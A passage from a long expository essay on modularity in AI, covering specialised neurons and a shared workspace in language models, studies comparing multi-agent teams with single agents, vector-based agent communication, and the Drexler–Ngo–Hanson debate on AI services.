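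To test whether the models needed these neurons, the researchers swapped in the neurons' activity from the other problem in the pair. Accuracy fell by 25.9% on other tasks in the same domain, but by only 2.5% on tasks in other domains. Disrupting the language neurons lowered accuracy by 20.4% on other language tasks and by less than 0.5% elsewhere. The models then made grammatical errors but could still largely reason, like the men with aphasia who could still calculate.

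GPT-2, a much older and weaker model that couldn't do the reasoning tasks, separated language from everything else but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning from each other. The divisions between kinds of reasoning may therefore develop as a model learns to reason, although one weak model is limited evidence.

Training doesn't penalise these models for using many neurons, so the need to save energy, which may favour modules in brains, can't explain the models' specialisation. Han and colleagues suggest that separate neurons stop different computations from interfering with each other and stop new learning in one domain from damaging skills in another. They also think that modularity may be a general property of intelligent systems. But their evidence is for specialisation, and this kind of modularity doesn't involve weak coupling, because the neurons for different kinds of reasoning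 are mostly in the same middle and late layers, where they read and write the same vectors.

Other searches for specialised units had less clear results. In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) chose the units in 16 models that were most active during a given kind of task, much as neuroscientists do with brain scans. Removing the units chosen for mathematics often impaired reasoning about other people's minds more than removing the units chosen for that reasoning did. Removing units with low activity sometimes did more damage than removing highly active ones.

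How researchers choose and remove units may explain some of this disagreement. Activity alone doesn't show that a unit is necessary. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) argues that some earlier evidence for a language network could come from removing a few neurons with extreme values, which can harm a model whatever those neurons normally do.

How selective the damage is also depends on how many units researchers remove. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025), removing the 0.5% of units most involved in grammatical agreement lowered performance on a grammar test by 5.34%, compared with 0.97% for random units. When 5% of units were removed, the drops were 15.17% and 12.72%, so the choice of units made much less difference.

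### A shared workspace in Claude

Specialised neurons help with unfamiliar problems only if the model can combine their results. In a study from the AI company Anthropic, Gurnee and colleagues searched the company's Claude models for something like the global workspace that may exist in the human brain.

The researchers first looked for the words a model is ready to produce. For each token in the vocabulary, they calculated which change to the residual stream would make the model more likely to produce that token, now or later in the text. They averaged these effects over 1,000 texts to get one direction per token. When the direction for "spider" is strongly active, the model is ready to produce that word, even if it never does.

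When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", it answers 8 without mentioning a spider, but the direction for "spider" is active in its middle layers. Replacing that direction with the one for "ant" changed the answer to 6. Across 50 such questions, these swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

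A workspace should make the same information available for many purposes. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent to those for China. Across 16 types of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, swaps like this worked in only 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled their strength. They worked best for countries and poorly for numbers, which the model may represent differently.

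To test how the model passes this information between tokens, the researchers inserted a concept into its vectors and asked it what it noticed. It named the concept 54% of the time. When they switched off the 1% of attention heads that best relayed the word directions, the rate fell to 9%. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads did not reduce the rate.

Some tasks don't need the workspace. In one test, the model read a Spanish passage, and the researchers replaced the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked to name a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The model apparently represents the language in more than one way, and continuing the text doesn't depend on the representation it uses to answer questions.

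The researchers also removed the ten most active word directions at each token, except those for words the model was about to say. Doing this across a wide range of layers reduced accuracy on two-step questions almost to zero. Performance on multiple-choice exams and on judging whether a text was positive or negative barely changed, but translation, summarising and sonnet writing became much worse. Performance on mathematical problems fell less when the model wrote out its steps, probably because the text then stored the intermediate results.

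The workspace is small compared with the rest of the vector. About 25 word directions were typically active at once, accounting for less than 10% of the variation in the model's activity. Picking 25 words from a vocabulary of 128,000 takes about 340 bits, not counting how strongly each one is active. That is about 20 times what one token can carry but only about 0.3% of the nominal capacity of V4-Pro's vector. This comparison is rough, because the models differ and the active words often have related meanings. When the model read lists of unrelated words, the workspace held only about six of them at a time.

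The method can find only concepts that a single token can name, and it shows which concepts are active but not how they relate to each other. It also finds little in the first third of the layers, either because the workspace isn't there or because the method can't detect it. Gurnee and colleagues do not claim to have found encapsulated modules around the workspace. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026), a commentary on the study, addresses the separate question of consciousness.

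This workspace may also serve a different purpose from the one in human brains. In a brain, a shared channel can connect parts that would otherwise exchange little information. The parts of a transformer already share a wide vector, so the word directions may instead give them a common format, which lets many later computations use the same result without a separate translation for each.

### Specialised, but not weakly coupled

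Of the three properties people call modularity, today's language models have one, specialisation. It is clearest in small groups of neurons and usually doesn't follow the boundaries between subjects or between experts. The models mostly lack narrow channels between their parts, except where written tokens are fed back in as input and, in a model such as V4-Pro, where access to text far back in a long document is compressed.

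Their parts generally don't learn separately either, though separate training can be a temporary stage. For V4, DeepSeek trained separate specialist models for areas such as mathematics, coding and following instructions. It then trained a single model to imitate them by having it write its own answers and moving its probabilities for each next token closer to the specialists'. The specialists don't remain as separate parts inside the final model.

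The success of these models is therefore good evidence that a system with specialised parts can be capable across many fields when those parts share information freely, but not that a system with weakly coupled parts could do the same.

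## Do several AI agents working together outperform one?

The parts inside a language model share information freely, but engineers often connect whole models much more loosely. In a multi-agent system, several copies of a model work in separate contexts and exchange written messages. In a single-agent system, one model does the whole task in one context and can look back at every earlier step. Comparing the two is the most direct test of weak coupling, because researchers can use the same model in both and change only how information passes from one step to the next.

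A fair comparison, unlike the one in the shelter puzzles, gives both sides the same material, tools and amount of computation from the start. Equal computation is the hardest of these to arrange.

### Which tasks suit a team?

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks. It used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and tested 260 combinations of model, design and task set. In an independent team, the agents never communicate, and the system joins their outputs without comparing them. A centralised team has an orchestrator, an agent that assigns the work and combines the results. In a decentralised team, the agents debate directly with each other. A hybrid team has an orchestrator and some direct communication between the other agents.

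Teams did best on tasks a junior financial analyst would do. The single agent succeeded on 34.9% of these tasks and the centralised team on 63.1%, a relative gain of 80.8%. To assess a merger, for example, one agent could read the regulatory news while another went through company filings and a third looked at the effect on operations. The single agent had to do these jobs one after another and made little progress on any of them.

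On crafting tasks in the game Minecraft, every kind of team succeeded 39% to 70% less often than the single agent. The single agent succeeded 56.8% of the time, the hybrid team 34.6% and the independent team 17.0%. To make a wall out of diorite, a kind of stone, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and made the wall. A centralised team had one agent look up the recipe, another check the inventory (which everyone could already see) and another make the wall. The agents spent effort on messages to each other that the task didn't need.

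The differences were smaller on the other four sets. The best team beat a single agent by 9.2% on web research, 5.6% on office tasks and 1.7% on command-line tasks, but every team did worse than a single agent on software engineering. Averaged over all teams and tasks, teams did 0.3% worse. Teams whose agents never communicated did worst on five of the six sets, so the poor results don't mean that agents should communicate less.

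Kim and colleagues set equal budgets for reasoning, but the reported successes per thousand tokens imply that centralised teams used about three times as many tokens as the single agent, averaged over all tasks. The extra computation may explain part of the teams' gain on financial tasks. Their losses on planning can't be due to a lack of computation, because they did more work than the single agent and still failed more often.

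In the study, independent agents failed on 63% of tasks, about 1.2 times the single agent's 53%. The study's error "amplification" factors, 17.2 for independent agents and 4.4 for centralised teams, estimate the extra work that coordination failures caused rather than the increase in failed tasks.

Teams also tended to stop helping when a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. This is partly because a more successful agent has less room to improve. An agent that succeeds 35% of the time could improve by as much as 186%, but one that succeeds 90% of the time can improve by only 11%. The exact threshold is doubtful because it is based on six sets of tasks that differ in many other ways. On the office tasks, the decentralised team did slightly better than a single agent that succeeded 62.9% of the time. In the researchers' statistical model, the term for this effect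 was no longer significant after they corrected either for the small number of task sets or for testing many terms at once.

Most of these teams were copies of one model. When the researchers mixed strong and weak models on the web research tasks, centralised teams scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams of only the stronger model, and decentralised teams scored 2 points higher. The models differed mainly in general ability, so this result provides little evidence about teams of specialists.

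### What if both sides think equally long?

Dat Tran and Douwe Kiela controlled computation more directly in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* by limiting the number of thinking tokens, which a model writes while reasoning. The limit did not include tokens in the question or the final answer. Their questions required following a chain of facts.

They tested five kinds of team. In the sequential team, a planner divided the question into steps, each worker passed its result to the next, and a final agent gave the answer. In the other four, agents worked on parts of the question in parallel, took different roles such as fact-finder and sceptic, debated, or answered independently and let a judge choose. The table gives average accuracy over four models and two sets of questions.

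| Limit on thinking tokens | Single agent | Debate team | Sequential team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 37.0% | 36.4% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 38.0% | 37.6% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 38.8% | 37.9% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 40.3% | 38.9% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 42.0% | 38.6% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 42.0% | 38.7% |

At 100 tokens, four of the five teams beat the single agent. That budget leaves almost no room for useful reasoning, and the teams may have benefited from their messages, which could hold some reasoning outside the limit. From 500 tokens upwards, the single agent had the best average, though the team with different roles came within 0.3 points at the highest limit.

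Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest of the four models, was an exception to the average result. On the harder questions, with a budget of 5,000 tokens, its debate team scored 47.0% and its single agent 41.9%. The single agent scored 45.5% when instructed to consider several interpretations before answering, so much of the difference may come from how thoroughly the model used its budget.

Giving a team and a single agent the same token limit also doesn't guarantee that they use the same number of tokens. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and a limit of 1,000 tokens, the sequential team wrote about twice as much reasoning as the single agent and still did worse. Of 1,175 questions, both got 265 right, only the single agent got another 124 right, and only the team got another 72 right. The team considered roughly twice as many people, places and things, which sometimes led it to an answer that the single agent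 missed, but it also drifted away from the question. In 23 of the 124 cases that only the single agent got right, the correct answer appeared in the team's reasoning but not in its final answer.

The argument from the data processing inequality depends on the single agent being ideal. Tran and Kiela tested a far from ideal case by corrupting the text the agent received. With the model Qwen3-30B, the single agent did better when they replaced 30% of the tokens with random ones, but the sequential team did clearly better when they replaced 70%. Covering up 70% of the tokens also favoured the team, but deleting tokens or adding irrelevant sentences did not. Dividing the work seems to help most when an agent can't easily tell good information from bad.

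### What must a message preserve?

A message can leave out clutter that would distract the next agent, but it can also leave out something important. Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Help?*, express this trade-off as a condition for a team to gain from passing on a message instead of the full context:

H(M | m) > β × [I(M; Y | X) − I(m; Y | X)].

Here M is everything in the first agent's context, m is the message it sends, X is the next agent's own instructions and starting information, and Y is what the next agent has to work out. The term on the left is the uncertainty about M that remains after reading m, or how much the message left out. The brackets contain the relay loss, which is how much more information about Y the full context gives than the message does, for someone who already knows X. The factor β sets how heavily lost information counts against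 the benefit of a shorter context.

For example, one agent might explore a house to find an egg, and another might fetch and heat it. Suppose the explorer's notes contain 1,000 bits and its message contains 10 of them, leaving out 990. If the message gives the egg's location and the second agent needs nothing else, the relay loss is zero and the condition holds for any β. If the second agent needs 20 bits from the notes and the message has only 10 of them, the relay loss is 10 bits. The condition becomes 990 > 10β, so the team gains if β is below 99.

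Yu and colleagues argue that β is higher for stronger models because they can find what matters in a long context and so need a summary less. But they didn't measure β, and they judged from each task's structure how much its messages needed to contain. The condition is therefore useful for thinking about a team's design, but it can't yet predict the team's score. It also assumes that removing information helps in itself, but a model that ignored irrelevant information perfectly would gain nothing from a shorter text.

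If messages can be as long as necessary, a team can provably reproduce any single agent's answer, because each agent can pass on its entire context and the next can continue from it. Separate contexts alone therefore don't put a team at a fixed disadvantage. Any such disadvantage has to come from limits on the team's messages or from how it divides the work.

### How do the results change with stronger models?

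The experiments used three models: Qwen2.5-7B (the weakest), GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3.5-27B (the strongest). ALFWorld is a simulated household in which agents find and move objects. In TravelPlanner, they plan a trip under hard constraints such as total budget and room type. To isolate the effect of short messages, the researchers compared each team with a single agent that followed the team's plan but kept the full context. They also tested an ordinary single agent free to organise its own work.

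The table shows differences in the share of tasks completed or plans that met the constraints. A difference of 0.1 is 10 percentage points.

| Task and model | Team minus single agent with the team's plan | Team minus ordinary single agent |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, Qwen2.5-7B | +0.194 | 0.000 |
| ALFWorld, GPT-4o-mini | +0.157 | −0.015 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-27B | +0.023 | −0.060 |
| TravelPlanner, Qwen2.5-7B | +0.017 | +0.017 |
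| TravelPlanner, GPT-4o-mini | +0.161 | +0.116 |
| TravelPlanner, Qwen3.5-27B | −0.233 | −0.177 |

The middle column supports the theory. On ALFWorld, where one agent can tell another where an object is in a short message, the team's advantage shrinks but doesn't disappear. The parts of a plan have to fit together on TravelPlanner, and there the team does much worse than a single agent with the strongest model.

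The right-hand column is more relevant to someone deciding whether to build a team, and it is less favourable to teams. On ALFWorld, the team had no advantage over an ordinary agent with any of the three models. These figures come from tests in which the agents first saw a few worked examples. Without examples, the team beat the ordinary agent by 0.179 with the weakest model and 0.045 with GPT-4o-mini, but lost by 0.008 with the strongest. Imposing the team's plan on a single agent seems to have made it perform worse, and the team's short messages then recovered some of the loss.

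On one of the trips, the traveller wanted three days in Tucson for at most $1,400, but the designers had divided the task so that the agents arranging transport, rooms, meals and sights were not given the limit. With Qwen3.5-27B, the team's plan cost $1,599, while the single agent, which was given the limit, stayed within it. The limit could be stated in only 11 bits, so bandwidth was not the obstacle. With GPT-4o-mini, the team still did better on this trip because the single agent did not book any rooms for the first two days.

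In an office task, one agent looked up information and another acted on it. The request set a deadline of "next Friday", which the benchmark counted as 8 December, but with Qwen3.5-27B the first agent wrote down 1 December. Its message had no place for the original words or the current date, so the second agent couldn't notice the mistake. Teams of this kind did worse on the office tasks with all three models. But Kim and colleagues found a small gain for debating teams on tasks from the same collection, so the outcome depends on how a team communicates as well as the task.

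To test whether lost information causes failures, Yu and colleagues removed the location and state of objects from the messages on ALFWorld. The success rate fell by 0.052 with the strongest model but by only 0.015, or about two tasks out of 134, with each of the others. Success fell in every case, as the theory predicts, but the small effect on the weaker models suggests that much of their benefit came from starting with a short context, whatever the message contained.

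### Why would stronger models need teams less?

A strong model often does well enough alone that a team can add little. It may also cope better with a long, messy context, so removing clutter helps it less. But a missing detail, such as a budget or date, harms a strong model at least as much as a weak one, because the strong model would have used it.

Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose three agents are each right 60% of the time on a yes-or-no question. If their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 64.8% of the time. If they all give the same answer on half of the questions and err independently on the rest, the figure drops to 62.4%. If they always agree, the vote is right 60% of the time, the same as a single agent.

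Liu, Kong and Pei (2026), in *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy*, use a mathematical model with shared errors, unreliable messages and limited contexts to study when dividing a fixed budget among many agents beats giving it all to one. In the simplest case, agents vote in groups of three, the winning answers are grouped in threes for another vote, and so on. Each agent is only slightly better than chance, and its errors are independent of the others'. Each vote of three multiplies this small advantage over chance by 1.5, but dividing the budget by three also makes each agent weaker. The team outperforms the single agent only if tripling one agent's budget would multiply its advantage by less than 1.5.

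Misunderstood messages reduce this gain at every level. In the same simple case, if the receiver misreads more than one vote in six, the lead over chance shrinks with each level, and a large enough team ends up guessing. Below that rate, adding levels makes the answer more reliable until other limits stop the improvement. Liu and colleagues checked such thresholds in simulations that follow the model's own assumptions, so the thresholds still need testing on real agents.

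The evidence suggests, but does not establish, that teams matter less for stronger models. The three models in the household and travel tests differ in age and maker as well as strength. Tran and Kiela found that both the single agent and the sequential team did better with newer Gemini models, and that the single agent usually stayed slightly ahead. But debate helped Gemini 2.5 Pro on the harder questions, contrary to what we would expect if strong models always needed teams less.

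### What if the material is too much for one agent?

Teams have a clearer advantage when a task consists of many separate searches. Suppose an investigator has to read 200 reports of 20,000 tokens each, four million tokens in total, and the model can hold one million at a time. Twenty agents could each read ten reports and send a lead agent a 1,000-token summary, so the lead agent would have only 20,000 tokens to read. This works well for finding every report that mentions a certain chemical, but it may fail if the answer depends on combining two details that no summary mentions.

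The lead agent's context still limits the team's size. If N agents each send m tokens, N × m can't exceed the lead agent's context limit. With a limit of one million tokens and messages of 1,000 tokens, it could read messages from at most 1,000 agents. Liu and colleagues point out that a larger team needs intermediate agents to summarise the summaries, and each extra level can lose more information. Without the context limit, their theory favours sending everything to one central agent.

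In Anthropic's 2025 research system, a lead agent sends out several others, which search the web in parallel and report back. This is breadth-first search, which explores many directions before going deep into any of them. Kim and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that its agents used 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. The increase over a single research agent is smaller. Tran and Kiela cite Anthropic to support the view that much of the advantage of such teams comes from doing more computation.

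A 2026 test suggests that dividing a broad search among agents can help even without a large increase in computation. In WideSearch, agents fill in a table from the web, such as the standard products of six drinks brands. Yu and colleagues split the six brands evenly among three agents, which exchanged no messages, and combined their results. The team and the single agent had the same limit of 30 steps. The score ranged from 0 to 1 and combined how many table entries were correct with how many were missing. The team beat the ordinary single agent by 0.114 with the weakest model, 0.141 with the middle one and 0.026 with the strongest.

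With the strongest model, the team was no better than the single agent at filling in whole rows correctly (0.338, compared with 0.345). An equal number of steps also doesn't guarantee equal computation, because a step takes more computation when the context is longer. Still, weak coupling should do little harm on this kind of task, since finding one brand's products rarely requires knowing another's.

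A team can also save time, since ten agents can search ten websites at once. Someone who needs an answer in five minutes might reasonably pay for more tokens. But this speed doesn't show that the team could answer questions that a single agent couldn't answer with more time.

### Can agents exchange vectors instead of words?

If narrow channels limit teams, widening them should help. Written messages consist of tokens, which can carry far less information than the models' internal vectors. *Beyond Tokens* (Liu, 2026) surveys 18 works on agents that skip at least part of the conversion to text and back.

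In one method, the sender transmits a weighted average of the input vectors for its possible next words. If it gives "river" a probability of 60% and "lake" 40%, it sends 0.6 times the vector for "river" plus 0.4 times the vector for "lake", instead of picking one word as it normally would. The receiver then gets both possibilities and their weights. Other methods take a vector from one of the sender's later layers, which reflects more of its reasoning, and either add it to a vector inside the receiver or place it next to the receiver's own input.

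The largest messages contain the key-value cache. As a model reads, each attention layer stores two vectors per token: a key, which helps later tokens find it, and a value, which holds the content they retrieve. The sender can pass on its whole cache, and the receiver can put it in front of its own. The receiver can then look back at the sender's text as if it had read it, without spending computation on reading it.

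Exchanging vectors is simplest when both agents are copies of the same model. The same vector can mean different things in two different models, even if both use vectors of the same length, so designers usually have to train a translator. Liu notes that a larger message can be less useful than a smaller one if it doesn't match the receiver's internal format. People can't read these messages, which makes mistakes and tampering harder to detect.

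Sending vectors instead of text saves time only if the transfer takes less time than the reading and writing it replaces. A one-gigabyte cache takes a tenth of a second to move at 10 gigabytes per second, but 80 seconds at 100 megabits per second. If the agents save two seconds by not converting to text, the exchange is worthwhile inside one computer but not over the slow connection. Setting up the transfer and fitting the vectors into the receiver take additional time.

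Researchers have not settled whether wider channels raise accuracy at equal compute. The studies in the survey use different models, hardware, text lengths and comparison systems, so Liu declines to rank their results. Some of the methods mainly avoid repeated computation, which can make a system faster without making it more accurate.

This would also be limited evidence about weak coupling, because widening the channel may remove a team's disadvantage by making the team more like a single agent. If an agent sends its entire cache to a copy of itself, the receiver has nearly the same information as if one agent had done both jobs.

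Better writing might achieve some of the same benefit. In *The Communication Bottleneck*, Suau, Ferrando and colleagues (2026) tested every pairing of 16 models on 2,450 arithmetic expressions. One model turned each expression into a word problem without mathematical symbols, and the other tried to recover the expression. The expression's structure is hard to preserve in words. For example, "the apples and the pears for each child" could mean (A + B) × C or A + B × C.

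The best pair, with GPT-5 as writer and Gemini 3.1 Pro as reader, recovered 92.9% of the expressions. At least 73.6% of all failures began with the writer, because they involved word problems from which none of the 16 readers could recover the original expression. When two of the larger Qwen3 models read the expressions in an exact notation, they recovered 85% to 88% of them, 18 to 20 percentage points more than they recovered from the best writers' word problems.

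The exact notation was still text, so the number of bits a token can carry did not cause this loss. Every open model trained on about 3,600 similar examples wrote clearer problems than Gemini 3.1 Pro did without such training. Agents that pass on plans or calculations may therefore gain a lot from a precise format before they need to exchange vectors. The experiment tested only short expressions, with the models' extended reasoning switched off, and most of what agents tell each other is harder to put in an exact notation.

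### Can leaderboards settle the question?

Public leaderboards include stronger systems than most controlled studies do. ARC-AGI-2 consists of visual puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few examples, and FrontierMath Tier 4 consists of research-level mathematics problems. Systems that coordinated many calls to a model led both leaderboards for a time before newer models overtook them.

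The newer models were also better trained, so this result doesn't establish that integration is better. A fair test would compare the newer model alone with the same model running in the older orchestration. If orchestration still helped, the leaderboard would have shown only that improving the model can matter more than adding orchestration.

Problem sets can also change between entries. If 5 of 50 problems have the wrong official answer, a solver that gets everything right scores 90%, then 100% once the organisers correct those answers. Scores from before and after such a change are not comparable unless someone reruns the older system.

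Some products that look like a single model make several attempts at a question in parallel and return the best one. If each attempt has a 20% chance of success and a perfect checker picks out any correct answer, ten independent attempts succeed 89% of the time. Such a system is close to a team of independent agents with a judge, and ten attempts use about ten times the computation of one. If a leaderboard lists it as a single model, readers can't tell whether it won because one context held all the information or because many separate contexts each had a chance to be right.

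## Would a system of specialists surpass humans or only be organised differently?

A drug company can develop a medicine that none of its employees could develop alone, even though they communicate mostly through meetings and documents. In this sense, weakly coupled specialists already surpass individual people. It is harder to say whether artificial specialists could surpass people at every task, including tasks that require many pieces of knowledge at once.

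In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a collective superintelligence as a large number of smaller intellects that together vastly outperform any existing system across many general fields. He expected it to do best on problems whose parts its members can solve and check independently. The members could be loosely or tightly integrated, and with enough integration they would become a single mind. A collective superintelligence would therefore be evidence for weak coupling only if its members remained loosely integrated.

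### Could a set of services do everything?

Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes general intelligence as a collection of AI services, each of which performs one kind of task, such as translating text or planning a route. Some services build new ones. When no existing service can do a task, they can train a specialist for it or combine several existing services. In time, the collection could do anything a single general-purpose agent could do, without being one mind with its own goals.

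Drexler argues that a unified agent would need all the same abilities as a system of specialists. An agent that drives cars and proves theorems must contain skills for each task and some way of deciding which to use. Combining these in one agent hides this structure but doesn't make it unnecessary. Specialists also have an advantage in learning, because separate systems can learn largely unrelated subjects, such as organic chemistry and financial management, at the same time.

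This is a good argument that a unified agent wouldn't be simpler, but it doesn't show that the parts can be weakly coupled. The shelter committee had all the facts that a single well-informed person would have had, but it had no way to bring them together.

Drexler says components can be distinct and still deeply integrated in their algorithms and internal representations. This makes his model more plausible, but it also means the services need not be weakly coupled. One of his examples of division of labour is a mixture of experts, in which the experts add their results to a shared vector. If services worked like this, their success would not show that narrow channels are enough.

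### Finding the right service

A collection of services also needs a way to match each task to a service. Drexler suggests representing both as vectors, so that similar tasks and services lie close together. A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity,

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|),

where a · b is the sum of the products of matching entries and |a| is the length of a. When no entry is negative, the result runs from 0 for vectors with nothing in common to 1 for vectors that point the same way.

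Suppose a vector has just three entries, for images, language and medicine. The task "describe what this chest X-ray shows" needs all three, so its vector is (1, 1, 1). A service that captions photographs has the vector (1, 1, 0), and one that translates medical documents has (0, 1, 1). Each has a similarity to the task of

2 / (√3 × √2) = 0.82.

Neither the captioning service nor the translation service can do the job, because the first has no medical knowledge and the second can't process images. Joining them wouldn't help much if the captioning service passed on only "a grey picture of ribs", which omits the faint shadow a doctor would look for. In Drexler's scheme, a slower service would train a new specialist to fill the gap, and if that failed, still slower services would do the necessary AI research.

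Searching for a match is fast. Drexler cites a method that finds 100 near neighbours among more than ten million vectors in milliseconds. Turning a request into the right vector is the difficult part, because the system has to recognise what the task involves. Fodor raised the same problem when he asked how a modular mind would recognise that a deal is taking place.

In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), Richard Ngo argues that a service that combines others to perform arbitrary new tasks would need a broad understanding of the world. The collection would then contain a general-purpose part, as the human brain seems to. Ngo expects Drexler to reply that this combining service could itself consist of narrower services. In that case, they disagree about how well a divided combining service would perform compared with an undivided one.

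### When is it better to keep a task together?

Some tasks may not divide usefully. Ngo gives the example of writing his reply to Drexler. He had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, drawn from conversations, essays and much background knowledge. That impression kept changing as he wrote. He doesn't see how one service could understand the ideas while another wrote the essay.

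Ngo objects to designs in which people specify what each module does and how it communicates with the rest, because he expects learned connections to work better. He doesn't rule out modular general intelligence. He adds that if any useful piece of computation counted as a service, each lobe of the human brain could be called one.

Handing work over can cancel the benefit of specialisation even when a task does divide. Suppose a job has ten steps that must all go right. A person gets each step right 95% of the time, and ten specialists each get theirs right 98% of the time. If the steps are independent, the person succeeds with probability 0.95^10, or 60%, and the specialists with probability 0.98^10, or 82%. Now suppose that each of the nine handovers between specialists loses an essential detail 5% of the time. Their chance of success falls to

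0.98^10 × 0.95^9 = 0.51,

which is worse than the person's, although every specialist is better at its own step. The specialists stay ahead only if fewer than about 3.4% of handovers go wrong. (This assumes that the person never forgets anything between steps, which is generous.)

In *How Lumpy AI Services?*, the economist Robin Hanson compares the problem in Drexler's model to a firm's decision about whether to make a part or buy it. A "lumpy" service covers a wide range of tasks because splitting them up would be much less efficient. Firms tend to keep work in-house when it needs close coordination with their main decisions, and to buy what a contract can easily describe. Hanson says most scholars today don't expect capitalism to produce a few giant firms, even without regulation, though Marx and Engels did, because smaller firms are usually more efficient unless there is a specific reason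 to be large. He thinks Drexler's critics give this history too little weight.

The comparison with firms has a weakness, because merging AI services can remove a barrier that remains between people when firms merge. The employees of merged firms still have separate brains and have to talk to each other, but engineers can train one set of parameters to do the jobs of two AI services, or let one service read the other's internal vectors.

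### Would a unified system eventually win?

Ngo also argues that if many services need similar abilities, merging them would be more efficient. A result in Drexler's own report supports this. Google trained one network to translate between 12 pairs of languages, and its translation quality came reasonably close to that of the best single-pair networks. It had 278 million parameters, no more than an earlier network for a single pair, while twelve separate networks of that size would have 3.3 billion in total. Sentences with the same meaning also produced similar vectors inside the network, whatever their language.

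Services could get some of this benefit without merging if they shared a component. Drexler's example is a self-driving car, which would rarely encounter children chasing balls if it learned only from roads. A separate component that models human behaviour could learn about this from playgrounds, and many other systems could use it too. But the car would then depend on the component's warning reaching it in time through the channel between them.

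Hanson quotes the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, who draws a different lesson from the history of machine learning. Shah says that systems trained end to end have beaten more structured ones at vision and language, and seem to be doing so in robotics. He expects services to come first, because structured systems tend to need less computation, but expects a unified agent to outperform them at most tasks once someone can build it.

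Engineers can train all the modules of a divided system together, so end-to-end training does not require an undivided structure. Shukor and colleagues trained divided models this way on images and text, and the models were about as accurate as undivided ones. In Mittal's experiments, a correct division even improved performance. The successes that Shah mentions are therefore better evidence for training the parts together than for removing the boundaries between them.

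Drexler replies that end-to-end training makes little sense for a general system. Driving and witty conversation have different inputs, outputs and measures of success, so he doubts that training one undifferentiated system on both would help. Language models have since weakened this reply, because a single model trained mainly to predict the next token can translate, write code and answer medical questions, tasks that once had separate systems. Physical skills are harder to learn this way because text contains few examples of how to move.

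Ngo also expects services to combine into something like an agent. For example, a company might remove its chief executive once an AI system gives better strategic advice and other AI systems carry it out. The result could be a single system with an open-ended goal such as maximising shareholder value. Drexler accepts that interacting services could develop agent-like behaviour and that people could use services to build agents.

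A system can pursue one goal without high-bandwidth communication between its parts, though. A company can pursue profit while its departments exchange only short reports, and a well-integrated system can work on several unrelated goals. Whether services become an agent matters a great deal for safety, but it is weak evidence of how strongly they are coupled.

### Interdependent parts and hand-built modules

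Yudkowsky (2002) makes a different case for integration in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*. He describes intelligence as a system of interdependent parts that specialise in internal functions as well as outside tasks. He compares an internally specialised part to the heart, which supplies oxygen to every part of the body rather than specialising in hunting or running. Losing the heart stops the whole body from working and doesn't just make the person slightly less capable.

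Similarly, a part of the mind that seems to do one job may support many others. Yudkowsky mentions evidence that the machinery for recognising faces also helps people learn other fine visual distinctions. Leaving it out of an AI system that doesn't need to recognise faces might therefore weaken other abilities too, which is a good reason to be careful about which specialists to omit.

The dependence of organs on each other is weaker evidence that cognitive specialists need to exchange a lot of information. The heart has a huge effect on the body but sends it very little information. Surgeons can replace it with a donor heart, which at first beats without working nerve connections to the recipient. The parts of the human mind also seem less dependent on each other than organs are, since people can lose most of their language and still calculate.

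Interdependence may be a bigger problem for improving a system than for running it. Yudkowsky imagines an eye that needs five independent genes, each present in 20% of a population. The chance of inheriting all five is 0.2^5, or 1 in 3,125, so evolution can't easily build such an eye unless most of the genes are already common. Likewise, if an improvement works only when five services change together, and each service's developer has an independent 20% chance of making the change, the improvement will almost never happen without a coordinator. Yudkowsky notes that a human designer, unlike evolution, can plan several changes together.

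In *From Constructionist to Constructivist A.I.*, Thórisson (2009) describes the mind as large, densely coupled and made of many different kinds of mechanism. Drawing on his experience of building systems from separately built parts, he argues that when researchers divide the mind into separate problems, they lose important connections that they can't restore by joining the finished pieces.

One of Thórisson's examples is a competition in which a robot has to find the registration desk at a conference, register, get to a lecture hall, give a two-minute talk about itself and answer questions. Some entries took nearly 20 researchers. His own projects included a radio host that learned not to interrupt its guests, and some of his systems had more than 80 modules. But programmers had fixed what each module could send and receive, so the systems couldn't reorganise themselves as they learned.

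He thinks such designs especially lack functions that involve the whole system, such as attention. Suppose someone calls the robot's name in a noisy hall. Its cameras should turn towards the voice, its speech recogniser should ignore other voices, and its planner should pause. The message "attend to the left" takes only a few bits, but it is useless if the speech recogniser came from another company and has no way to receive it.

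In this example, extra bandwidth would not help because the modules are closed. Thórisson concludes that AI systems will have to organise their own structure rather than have people build it by hand. Today's neural networks partly do this, since training determines what most of their connections do, but engineers still choose the overall design. His argument therefore implies a limit for hand-built collections of specialists, but not for specialists that learn how to communicate.

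### Which human limits would a machine escape?

People specialise mainly because they learn slowly and have little time. Machines can avoid much of this problem because, as Drexler points out, they can pool their experience. If 100,000 self-driving cars each drive for an hour a day, their developer collects 100,000 hours of experience daily. A person driving an hour a day would need 274 years to gain as much.

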